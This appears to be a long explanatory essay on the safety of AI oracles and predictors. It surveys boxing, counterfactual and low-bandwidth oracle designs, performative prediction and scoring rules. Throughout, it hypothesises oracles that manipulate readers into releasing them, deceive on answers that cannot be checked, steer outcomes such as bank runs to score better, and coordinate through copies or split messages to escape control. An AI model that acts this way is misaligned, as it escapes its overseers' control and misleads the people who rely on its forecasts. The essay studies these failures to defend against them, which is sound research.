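Other methods try to change what the oracle is aiming for. If its trainers reward good answers, it may do better by taking control of the reward than by earning it. If they write its goal down directly, they need exact definitions of ideas like truthfulness, and a capable agent will exploit any gap between the definition and what they meant. Armstrong's own technique, "utility indifference", adjusts an agent's goals so that it gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely. This covers only events that the designers have thought of, and it requires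 an agent whose goals they can edit. (Armstrong later developed a related idea into the counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only on occasions when nobody reads its answer.)

Combining several controls would help, because the AI could then escape only if several of them failed. But each control has to keep working against a system that may be smarter than its designers and has a reason to defeat it.

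### Oracles in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares four kinds of highly capable AI. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, a sovereign pursues broad aims on its own, and a tool is software not designed to pursue goals. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading guide to the chapter, summarizes his argument that each kind could more or less imitate the others. An oracle could give step-by-step instructions for doing what a genie would have done, or even write the program for a genie. Choosing an oracle therefore does little to limit what people could eventually do with the system. Bostrom thought its advantage was that it allows more precautions, since builders can both confine it and give it a fairly simple goal.

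Bostrom imagined an oracle whose goal is to give truthful, non-manipulative answers and otherwise affect the world as little as possible. It might work only from a stored copy of the internet and use no more than a fixed number of computing steps. Bostrom also noticed that an oracle rewarded for being right as often as possible across all future questions has a reason to manipulate people into asking easy ones. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that such an oracle could also make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Bostrom's remedy was to give the oracle the goal of answering a single question, already loaded into its memory, and then shutting down. Its operators would reset the machine before asking another question.

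LawZero's design has similar features, including a fixed dataset and a predictor that keeps no memory between questions. But Bostrom was describing an agent's goals, which depend on how the agent understands them. The instruction "use only the designated resources" refers to objects such as computers and memory chips. A very intelligent AI might find that some of our basic categories are mistaken, as chemists did when they learned that phlogiston, the substance they had used to explain fire, doesn't exist. The AI would then have to decide what the instruction means in its new picture of the world. Bostrom wanted the spirit of the goal to survive such a change but had no way to ensure it.

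### Using an oracle one does not trust

Bostrom argued that even an oracle with the wrong goals could be useful if people asked it questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Many mathematical questions are like this. Finding a proof may take more insight than any human has, but a simple program can check every step, so people can confirm the theorem whatever the oracle's motives are.

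When checking every answer is impractical, the operators can check a random sample. Suppose an oracle gives thousands of answers and 10% of them are false. The chance that 50 randomly chosen answers are all correct is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a sample with no errors would be good evidence that the error rate is below 10%. Bostrom pointed out that this works only for answers people can check. A deceptive oracle could answer all of those correctly and lie about the rest, which might include the questions people most need help with, such as whether a new AI design will stay safe once it is more intelligent than its designers.

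Bostrom also suggested building several oracles, with slightly different code and information, and releasing an answer only if they all agree. A question can have many false answers but only one true one, so oracles that cannot communicate should agree on the truth more easily than on a particular lie. If each of three oracles picked at random from 100 possible lies, all three would pick the same one only once in 10,000 times. But real oracles wouldn't pick at random, and if their builders trained them on similar data in similar ways, they might have similar goals and independently reach the same misleading answer. Bostrom described the method as only a slight mitigation.

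People could also ask an untrusted oracle for hints. They might show it a supposedly safe AI design and ask for any serious flaw in twenty words or fewer. If it names a real flaw, engineers can confirm it themselves. Bostrom advised against asking too many such questions, because each answer gives the oracle another chance to influence its readers and a sufficiently persuasive oracle might not need many words.

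An oracle could be dangerous even if it worked perfectly, because it would give whoever controlled it enormous power. Bostrom's suggestions included an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that answering would be catastrophic. LawZero's guardrail works on the same principle. Both depend on honest predictions of harm, because an oracle whose goals favored the catastrophe could falsely predict that its answer was harmless.

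### Could a powerful AI be a tool?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, challenged the assumption that an oracle must be an agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his assessment of a research group that Yudkowsky had co-founded, he complained that *Thinking Inside the Box* seemed to treat an oracle as an "agent trapped in a box". He proposed a system more like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but has no goal that tricking someone into taking it would serve.

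Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as a change in one line of a program. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with the likely results and the alternatives so that a person can decide what to do. Critics had objected that a tool might take dangerous steps to gather more data. Karnofsky replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed, and that if more data would help, it could report that and let people decide whether to collect them.

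Yudkowsky answered that this sounds simpler in English than it would be in mathematics. Google Maps can't compare every possible route, so it relies on shortcuts that experts designed for road networks. Harder problems require new methods. Mathematicians and programmers needed about 30 years of work, and finally a cluster of computers, to show that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position. An AI that surpassed human planners in every field would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is far more open-ended than scoring a list of routes.

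Yudkowsky also worried about the display step. Suppose the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can check this by reading the sequence, so the designers ask for plans that people can understand. The tool then needs a measure for choosing among explanations. If the measure is how good the outcome is, a false explanation may score highest because it gets people to follow the plan. If the measure is whether the user's beliefs come true, the tool can succeed by making a self-fulfilling pessimistic forecast. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

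Grace's guide describes a related problem with previews of a plan's results. A short description can't cover everything about the future, so the system has to choose what to mention. If it can't identify which details people would object to, it can omit them without intending to deceive.

These objections are strong against a program that selects explanations by their effects on the user, but weaker against Karnofsky's proposal, in which the program is supposed to report its calculation whatever the user then does. Yudkowsky was right that nobody had specified such a reporting step for a highly intelligent system, but he hadn't shown that any specification would include a preference about the user's reaction. LawZero's predictor makes this step smaller by reporting a probability for a stated claim. It can also return the intermediate statements it relied on, which must contribute to the prediction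 and not merely please the reader.

People might also turn a tool into an agent because it is convenient. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described routinely writing ordinary programs that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky thought the remedy for reckless deployment was security against the people who would do it, since they would probably ignore any theory of safe goals too. This seems reasonable, but it means that a safe predictor does not make the systems built around it safe.

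### What if the system never had a stake?

*Thinking Inside the Box* is mostly about how to control an agent that already exists. Bengio and colleagues describe this tradition as "containing a fully-formed superintelligence". They plan instead to "train the AI within the box", so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

Consequence invariance addresses $U$ in the formula for the oracle's choice, because training never rates the courses of events that might follow an answer. If the city asks a predictor trained this way about the data centre, it should estimate the chance of a shortage from the records, and the 5% and 60% chances of new computers should not affect its answer.

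This would also change the purpose of the other controls. A sealed room and a restricted channel would mainly protect against mistakes and against people who wanted to misuse the answers, because the system would no longer be searching for a way around them. The designers would have to define a training target and get the system close enough to it, instead of defining "truthful" or "low impact" precisely enough to stop an agent with a reason to misread them from doing so.

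The older argument still applies if the predictor acquires goals anyway. Yudkowsky had argued before 2012 that even a question-answering AI needs goals, because it must decide how to think, which information to seek and which of countless possible answers to give. Such a system does need something that makes accurate answers more likely than random ones, and in the LawZero design this is training on the fixed dataset. But a preference for calculations that explain the data is different from a preference about what happens in the city. It is less clear that the two would stay separate in a system that had to plan long investigations and choose its own methods.

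Bostrom also warned in his chapter that a powerful search can find solutions its designers never imagined. In one experiment, researchers used an automated search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the usual capacitor. The search found a circuit that acted as a radio receiver and picked up signals from computers in the laboratory. He feared that a much stronger search might find plans that involved taking over more computers or removing people who could interrupt it.

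The oscillator search tested every design on physical hardware and kept those that produced the right signal, so anything in the room that helped produce the signal could affect the result. Under consequence invariance, training cannot reward a predictor for a trick that works by influencing the people who read its predictions. However, training also runs on physical computers, and a network could still exploit a fault in the code that calculates its loss, so engineers still have to implement the rule correctly.

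The other half of the 2012 argument, that people react to answers and so $P(w \mid a)$ changes with the answer, remains true under the rule. Accurate instructions for making a poison, for example, can help a murderer. Bostrom also warned that a user might follow an oracle's plan and get a result that met the request but was nothing like what they wanted. If a hospital asks which of several policies is most likely to shorten its waiting list, a predictor with no preference about the outcome might correctly answer that it is turning away all new patients.

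## Can rewarding accuracy itself reward manipulation?

A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy can still have a reason to prefer some outcomes to others. Suppose its employer publishes each forecast and later scores it against what happened. Some outcomes are easier to predict than others, so the forecaster can raise its score by making forecasts that steer people towards the predictable ones.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

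A newspaper announces a probability $q$ that a certain bank will suffer a run this month, and the bank's customers read it. If $q$ is below 0.3, few of them worry, and the chance of a run is 10%. If $q$ is above 0.7, they hurry to withdraw their money, and the chance is 98%. Between those values the chance rises in a straight line:

$$f(q) = 0.10 + 2.2\,(q - 0.3).$$

(The example adapts one by Oesterheld and colleagues, who use a smooth curve and other numbers.)

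An announcement $q$ is a fixed point if $f(q) = q$, meaning it is still correct after the customers have reacted. The three fixed points here are 0.10, 0.98 and about 0.47, which comes from solving the equation for the sloping part. An honest forecaster could announce any of them.

Their Brier scores are very different, however. The expected loss is

$$f(q)\,(1 - f(q)) + (q - f(q))^2.$$

The second term is zero at every fixed point, as it is for any honest report. But the first term, which measures how unpredictable the event is, now also depends on the announcement. It is largest when the chance of a run is 50% and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes certain.

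| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 47% | 47% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 98% | 0.10 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.02 |

A forecaster that minimizes its expected loss announces a 98% chance of a run. Without saying anything false, it causes a run that would have had only a 10% chance if it had announced 10%.

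The score rewards the forecaster for steering towards whichever outcome it can make more certain, whether that outcome is good or bad. If the chance of a run among calm customers were 1% instead of 10%, announcing 1% would have a loss of about 0.01, and the same forecaster would keep everyone calm.

The forecaster's influence would not show in its record. If it announced 98% for a hundred such banks, about 98 would have runs, and its record would look excellent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that the problem is general, because a predictor can actively shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. To detect the influence, somebody has to change the forecast and see whether the outcome changes too. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops tests based on such interventions.

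Most published forecasts don't have this much power. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, a public forecast becomes self-fulfilling only when it is common knowledge and people organize their behaviour around it. The paper finds the effect strongest in finance, where the people who read a forecast also determine the outcome, as a bank's customers do. In an election, a forecast can have the opposite effect, because supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win may stay at home.

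### Stable predictions and optimal predictions

A performative prediction changes the probability of the event it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term to machine learning. In one of its examples, a lender predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result when somebody uses a model with parameters $\theta$ to make decisions. The model's performative risk is its average loss $\ell$ on those data:

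$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta).$$

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data the predictions have to match. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, counting the benefit of any change it makes to the data. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model would on the data it produces. In the bank example, all three fixed points are stable, but only 98% is optimal.

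How developers train a forecaster determines which of these it reaches. Suppose they publish forecasts for many similar banks, look at the results and retrain the forecaster to match them. If it starts by giving each bank a 50% chance of a run, 54% of the banks have runs, so it moves to 54%. The next rounds take it to 63%, 82% and finally 98%. If it starts at 40%, it moves to 32%, then 14%, and settles at 10%. Supervised training behaves like this in smaller steps, because each update treats the recorded outcome as fixed. It can therefore produce forecasts that lead to bank runs, even though nothing in the training favoured runs.

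When the reward is the score of a published forecast, policy-gradient learning instead strengthens whichever forecasts scored well, including those that did so by changing the outcome. If it explores widely enough, it reaches 98% from either starting point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other routes to the same result. For example, a model might compare several answers and give the one with the best expected score, or competition between companies might favour models that make their own forecasts come true.

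Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a stable point if the loss is well-behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. If people react too strongly to the model, retraining may never settle.

There may even be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast lets it happen. Repeated retraining would switch the forecast between 0% and 100% forever. A forecaster that minimized its Brier loss would announce exactly 50%, and the outbreak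 would then be certain.

Safety researchers and statisticians can have different goals. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes its goal as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about. By that standard, the forecaster that announces 98% succeeds.

### Can a better scoring rule remove the incentive?

The forecast of 98% was at least correct. It could be correct because the curve is flat at that point, so a slightly different announcement would not have changed the chance of a run. Where the curve slopes, the forecast that scores best is usually wrong as well as manipulative.

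A variant of a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how rewarding accuracy can reward manipulation. The coin's chance of heads is 60%, plus three-tenths of the amount by which the announced forecast exceeds 50%. The forecast matches the true chance only at 64.3%, where the expected Brier loss is 0.230. If the forecaster announces 75% instead, the true chance is 67.5% and the expected loss falls to 0.225, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. A small exaggeration adds only the square of the forecast's error to the loss, while the loss from the coin's unpredictability falls roughly in proportion to the change in the chance of heads.

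Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report that scores best is usually not honest. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, honesty is the only best report when forecasts have no influence. But for any such rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point (a forecast that matches the probabilities it brings about) in which the forecaster scores better by announcing something else. If the link between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the probability that the best report is honest is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome zero probability.

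With two outcomes, a scoring rule can reduce the dishonesty to any level the designers choose, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect the outcome. It does so by making accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. Suppose the outcome's probability moves at most one point for each point the forecast moves, and the designers will accept an error of 0.01. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, accuracy near two-thirds then matters about 130,000 times as much as accuracy near one-half. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half, and they warn that an AI trained this way might be much worse at predicting probabilities near one-half. They also prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this kind of imbalance.

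Even such a rule would not protect the bank, because when there are several fixed points, it still favours either the highest or the lowest. Designers who knew that runs were bad could choose a rule that favours the lowest, but that would build a preference about outcomes into the score.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. If designers know only a limit on the forecast's influence, then whichever rule they choose, the worst-case error grows at least in proportion to that limit while the influence is small. Many practical questions have more than two answers, such as which of five parties will win an election.

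Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using the Brier score and 948 randomly generated links between forecast and outcome. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the error produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the cases the distance was at least 0.138, equivalent to moving about ten points. The links were all linear and not drawn from real data, so the simulations show that large errors are easy to produce but not how often they would occur in practice.

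Other remedies replace the ordinary score. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and finds that, with them, a simple class of scoring rules discourages manipulation. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the probability it brings about. In the bank example, this would remove the term for unpredictability and give all three fixed points a loss of zero.

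Nobody observes the true probability, only whether a run happened. One solution is to use two independent outcomes, $y_1$ and $y_2$, that followed the same announcement under the same conditions. The average value of $(q - y_1)(q - y_2)$ is exactly the squared gap between $q$ and the true probability. This might work for thousands of similar loan applicants, but a particular bank goes through a particular month only once, so there is no second outcome to use.

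### Past records leave the question open

Developers could remove the reward for causing a run by training only on events that the predictor could not have influenced, as Bengio and colleagues require. But this doesn't determine what the predictor will do once people read its answers.

Suppose the training records cover a thousand banks, 10% of which had runs, and nobody published a forecast for any of them. One predictor learns to estimate what happens when nobody reads its answer. Another learns to search for the answer that will score best, given any effects the answer has. On the old records, both output 10% and have the same loss. After release, the first still outputs 10%, while the second outputs 98%.

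Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who also worked on the proofs about scoring rules, made this argument in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) and coined the term "consequence-blind" for a predictor that ignores its own influence. "Underspecification" means that the training data fit several kinds of behaviour equally well. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out, the data contain no case in which the model's prediction changed the outcome, and none in which it should have but didn't. Training therefore doesn't push the model towards or away from consequence-blindness. The data do contain people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, so a model could learn to reason that way too.

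There is some reason for optimism. Rubi and Johannes observe that maximizing a score takes more computation than reporting a probability. Both require an estimate of how likely each outcome is, but the maximizer also has to calculate which report would score best. This extra calculation never improves the score on past records, so training may well produce the simpler, honest reporter.

A predictor can report honestly and still consider the effects of its predictions. Suppose announcing an 80% chance of some event would make the chance 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. A predictor that maximizes its score chooses 80%, because the outcome is then more certain. An honest predictor that considers its influence has no preference between the two, so its choice depends on something else, perhaps just which answer it considers first. It might therefore choose the answer with the worse effects,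 even though nobody trained it to.

If an oracle predicts that a plan will end in disaster, people will drop the plan and the prediction will not come true. Rubi and Johannes accept this as a partial safeguard against harmful fixed points, but it fails when each person does better by acting on the bad news in a way that fulfills it. For example, a customer who reads that a bank run is 98% likely should withdraw their money, even though all the customers would be better off if nobody did. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that a forecast only has to look good to its readers, who are poor judges of complicated events far in the future. It also warns that highly predictable worlds are not generally good, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

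Consequence-blindness also has a drawback. In the outbreak example, a blind predictor would forecast a large outbreak, officials would impose distancing, and the forecast would turn out to be wrong. The forecast would still have been useful, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a prediction of what will happen.

### Influence through other models and through copies

A predictor that ignores its own influence can still make a self-fulfilling forecast if other predictors are involved. Suppose two newspapers each use an AI to forecast the bank run. Each AI makes its forecast as if nobody will read it, but takes into account that customers will read the other's. If the first AI predicts that the second will announce 98%, it correctly concludes that a run is 98% likely and announces that too. The second does the same with the first's forecast. Both would also be right if both announced 10%.

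Rubi and Johannes describe this problem with two companies whose oracles forecast the price of semiconductors. If each oracle keeps revising its answer in response to the other's, together they carry out a search for a fixed point, although neither takes account of its own influence. A single oracle can have the same problem if people ask it the same question several times in different words, because its published answer to one version affects the outcome of the others. (This is a difficulty for the proposal to score only unread answers.)

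Copies of a predictor create a subtler channel for manipulation. Suppose both newspapers run identical copies of one predictor. A copy that considers only what its own answer causes will treat the other's answer as fixed. A copy could instead reason that the other will give the same answer, since they run the same calculation, so choosing 98% means choosing it for both newspapers. Philosophers call the first way of reasoning causal and the second acausal.

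The acausal kind could matter even if no one read this copy's answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that a predictor might reason this way about a world in which it doesn't exist, if similarly trained models do. A predictor might also give a less accurate answer now if it expected its copies to do the same and make one another's later questions easier. Rubi and Johannes point out that this would undo the benefit of training a model to care only about the current question.

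It is unclear whether trained networks would reason acausally at all. Ordinary training does not reward it, and Rubi and Johannes hope that causal reasoning is the default. However, an acausal reasoner could behave the same as a causal one on past records, so good training results wouldn't distinguish them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that it is probably not enough for a predictor to disregard its own answers, and that people would have to ask it about worlds containing no powerful AI. Such answers would be less useful in a world full of AI.

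### What do language models do?

There is still little direct evidence on whether language models exploit the influence of their own forecasts. In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) tested a related ability by giving GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro increasing amounts of information about George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that market prices help shape the economic conditions they are supposed to reflect. The models then forecast the market's direction during the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis, using data that Park had disguised so that they could not just remember the answers. Knowing the theory affected accuracy differently across models.

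These were past prices, so no forecast could have affected them. The results suggest that models differ in how well they use the idea of a feedback loop, but don't show whether a model would exploit one.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes a more direct approach, giving language models the test from Krueger and colleagues in which cooperating lowers reward now and raises it in the next round. A consequence-blind model should not cooperate. According to the post, ordinary pretraining is likely to produce blindness, but a model might fail the test because it has learned to pursue goals or because it is imitating people who do.

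Krueger's test is hard to apply to a finished language model, mainly because it was designed to evaluate training methods. A finished model has to be told what it is trying to achieve, and the wording of that instruction could affect the result. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from imitation. The post treats failures that imitation can't explain as the most worrying.

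### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes a remedy that changes both the question and the score. A decision-maker asks for a separate forecast for each action they might take, so people's reaction to the forecast is now part of the question. In the outbreak example, the correct forecasts are a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and 0% with it, and publishing them does not make them false.

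The forecaster can still influence which action the decision-maker takes. Suppose a regulator can lend money to a struggling bank or leave it alone. The bank has a 50% chance of surviving with the loan and a 25% chance without it. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the regulator lends, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it falsely reports a 20% chance with the loan, the regulator leaves the bank alone. The false forecast is then never scored, and the forecaster's expected loss on its honest 25% forecast is only 0.19. Hudson takes these probabilities from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve the problem for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always chooses the action with the best forecast.

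Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. Steering the regulator towards a more predictable action no longer raises a forecaster's score, because it makes the task easier for all the forecasters equally.

A forecaster can also lose by lying. Suppose the liar reports a 20% chance with the loan, the honest forecaster reports 50%, and the regulator uses the more optimistic forecast for each action. The regulator lends, and the liar's expected loss is 0.34 against the honest forecaster's 0.25, so the liar scores −0.09. If both tell the same lie, the regulator doesn't lend and both score zero, but either could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing its own report, the decision-maker takes the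 best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this property must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to get this property by accident.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Forecasters with different information might behave differently, and Hudson names this as the main theoretical gap.
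- The list of actions has to be detailed. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can predict that they won't enjoy the meal and so lead them to order something cheap, which makes the prediction come true.
- The decision-maker has to use the forecasts in a suitable way, such as by trusting the most optimistic one. The rule gives only a weak incentive for honesty about actions that the decision-maker doesn't take, unless they sometimes choose at random.

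The conditional questions are essential too. Suppose two newspapers publish ordinary forecasts of the bank run, customers react to the average, and an editor applies the zero-sum score. If one newspaper honestly forecasts 10% and the other forecasts 98%, the average is 54% and the chance of a run rises to 63%. The second newspaper wins because its forecast is closer to 63%. Without conditional questions, competition would therefore reward a newspaper for making the run more likely. Conditional questions could prevent this only if someone could list the ways in which thousands of customers might react, which is much harder than listing a regulator's two options.

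Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks learn from the effect of their forecasts on the decision. Networks trained with an ordinary accuracy score became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose but less accurate about actions in general, because they learned to steer the decision towards predictable outcomes. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept improving.

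A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Training without any reward for influence, which Hudson compares to training only on historical data, reduced the manipulation. Zero-sum training with two different forecasts from the same network reduced it faster and further, perhaps because this training led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions.

To use the zero-sum score on real decisions, developers would have to train on outcomes that the forecasts helped cause, which consequence invariance forbids. In the discussion section of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson questions whether the alternative, training only on data that predictions never affected, can teach a model to behave well once its predictions do have effects. But Hudson concedes that joint scoring is hard to build into pretraining, and suggests using it afterwards,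 in controlled settings, to remove any manipulation the model has learned.

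## Can a model be scored as if nobody would read its answer?

A predictor trained on old records has never given an answer that anybody read, so its training does not determine how it will behave once people read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a design they called the counterfactual oracle, which is trained while people are using it but scored only on a few randomly chosen answers that nobody sees.

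### An oracle that can always escape

The 2012 argument about oracles left open how well an AI could manipulate people through text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore model the worst case, in which the oracle picks one output from a list and at least one of those outputs, $e$, always leads its readers to release the oracle. Only release earns the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximizes its reward picks $e$ whatever the question was. A design that is safe under this assumption should also be safe with a less persuasive AI.

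One crude solution is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is then final before the readers act, so it gains nothing from $e$. But it also gains nothing from a correct answer, so it has no reason to give one.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

With the counterfactual oracle, a random draw after each answer decides whether people will read it. Usually they do, but only after the system has given the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Perhaps once in a hundred questions, the system permanently hides the answer from people, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic program then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for the accuracy of the hidden answer.

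Let $F$ be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and let $o$ be the oracle's answer. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. If $S$ is minus the squared error, the expected reward is

$$P(E)\left[-\operatorname{Var}(F \mid E) - \left(o - \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]\right)^2\right].$$

Nobody reads an erased answer, so the answer cannot change the average of $F$ or its variance (how widely $F$ spreads around that average). The oracle therefore cannot change the variance term, whereas a forecaster scored on published answers could gain by making the outcome more predictable. The other term is zero when $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer, so this is the best answer. The oracle no longer gains by giving the output $e$, because its reward is zero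 whenever people read the answer.

The chance of an erasure, $P(E)$, multiplies the whole expression. Making erasures rarer slows down learning but doesn't change the best answer.

The scoring rule needs more care if the oracle also chooses what to predict. Suppose someone asks which party is most likely to win an election, and how likely that is, when the true chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. Under the squared error, an honest forecast about the favourite has an expected reward of −0.25, while one about the weakest party has −0.16 because its defeat is easier to predict, so the oracle would name the weakest party. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this with a different proper rule, for example $2oF - o^2$, where $o$ is the probability the oracle states and $F$ is 1 if the named party wins and 0 if it loses. The expected rewards for honest forecasts are then 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names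 the favourite.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers saw one, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle, a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, learned only from erased answers.

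The company would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast, so the trained oracle forecasts 6. When people read this forecast, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only forecast that would still be correct after publication is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The oracle's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. Even a perfectly trained oracle's published answers would be wrong, because each company would earn 30% more than its forecast. The squared error, averaged over the 26 companies, would be about 19.

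The experiment confirms that the oracle learns what the formula predicts, but it is a weak test of safety. The network could not plan or model its readers, and each company had only one self-consistent forecast, so a manipulative oracle would have had no others to choose from.

### What erasures add to old records

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restates the design in ordinary machine learning terms. The oracle trains on labelled examples, its answers cannot influence the labels, it keeps learning after release, and a random draw decides which cases it learns from. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the post, argues that because the draw happens after the oracle has answered, the training cases cannot differ noticeably from the others if the oracle cannot predict the draw.

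This gives erasures an advantage over old records. A predictor might give the self-consistent forecast whenever it predicts that people will probably read its answer. On old records, it could detect that nobody will read the answer, forecast 6, and get a perfect score. In live use, it would forecast 10.5. With random erasures, it cannot tell which answers will be read, so it forecasts 10.5 even when the answer is erased. In those cases the company earns 6, the squared error is 20.25, and training pushes the forecast down. Rubi and Johannes also note that training on live erasures could produce a different model from training on old records.

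The design nearly satisfies consequence invariance, because no update depends on what people did after reading the answer being scored. But the oracle keeps learning, and answers people read last month may have changed the companies it is scored on this month. LawZero's rule prevents this by requiring the dataset to be fixed before training starts.

All of this assumes that the trained network pursues the reward its designers wrote down. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the post announcing the work, a reader asked whether the design just assumes that the AI will cooperate. Armstrong replied that designers choose the reward, so they can make it cover only the current question. But a network trained on that reward could still acquire a broader aim that scores equally well. *Counterfactual Oracles* lists this among the design's unsolved problems.

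### Answers too short to be dangerous

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can output. In the extreme case it can say only "yes" or "no", and neither word is likely to persuade anyone to release it. More generally, its designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, or they restrict the oracle to a list of answers they consider safe.

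The oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read the answer. For example, the oracle might predict which share on a stock exchange will do best over the next week, and earn 1 if that share comes first, 0 if last, and something in between otherwise. This violates consequence invariance, because naming a share may lead people to buy it and so raise its price. The design therefore works best for questions whose correct answer stays the same whether or not anyone reads it, and worst when the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

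On the other hand, the designers don't need to define a correct answer in advance. Suppose a foundation wants to know which of many research projects to fund. It can fund the oracle's choice along with another picked at random, and later reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The foundation's judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

The oracle's reward must be final before the next question is asked. If the oracle collected rewards over many questions, it could give a series of answers that were individually harmless but together formed a dangerous message.

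Two separate oracles could do the same. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, enough for 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can check the answer only when they have both halves, each oracle can supply half of a 10-bit message that persuades them to release both oracles. To prevent this, the designers have to check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. This is possible only if the question breaks into parts that people can check one at a time.

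### Is it the wrong world?

The most common objection to the counterfactual oracle is that people usually want to know what will happen, and the oracle predicts what would have happened if they hadn't read its answer. Armstrong accepted this in the post *Contest* (2019), describing the answer as being "about another world, that we don't inhabit". Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, adds that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. An answer that assumes no influence is therefore false once people use it as they intended.

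This doesn't matter for questions like tomorrow's weather, where the outcome is the same in both worlds. People can sometimes rephrase other questions to avoid the problem. Armstrong gives the example of a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder promises that if the answer is erased, they will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare the results. The oracle then predicts which team would beat the others most consistently. The funder can use this answer because a team's ability probably doesn't depend much on whether the funder read it.

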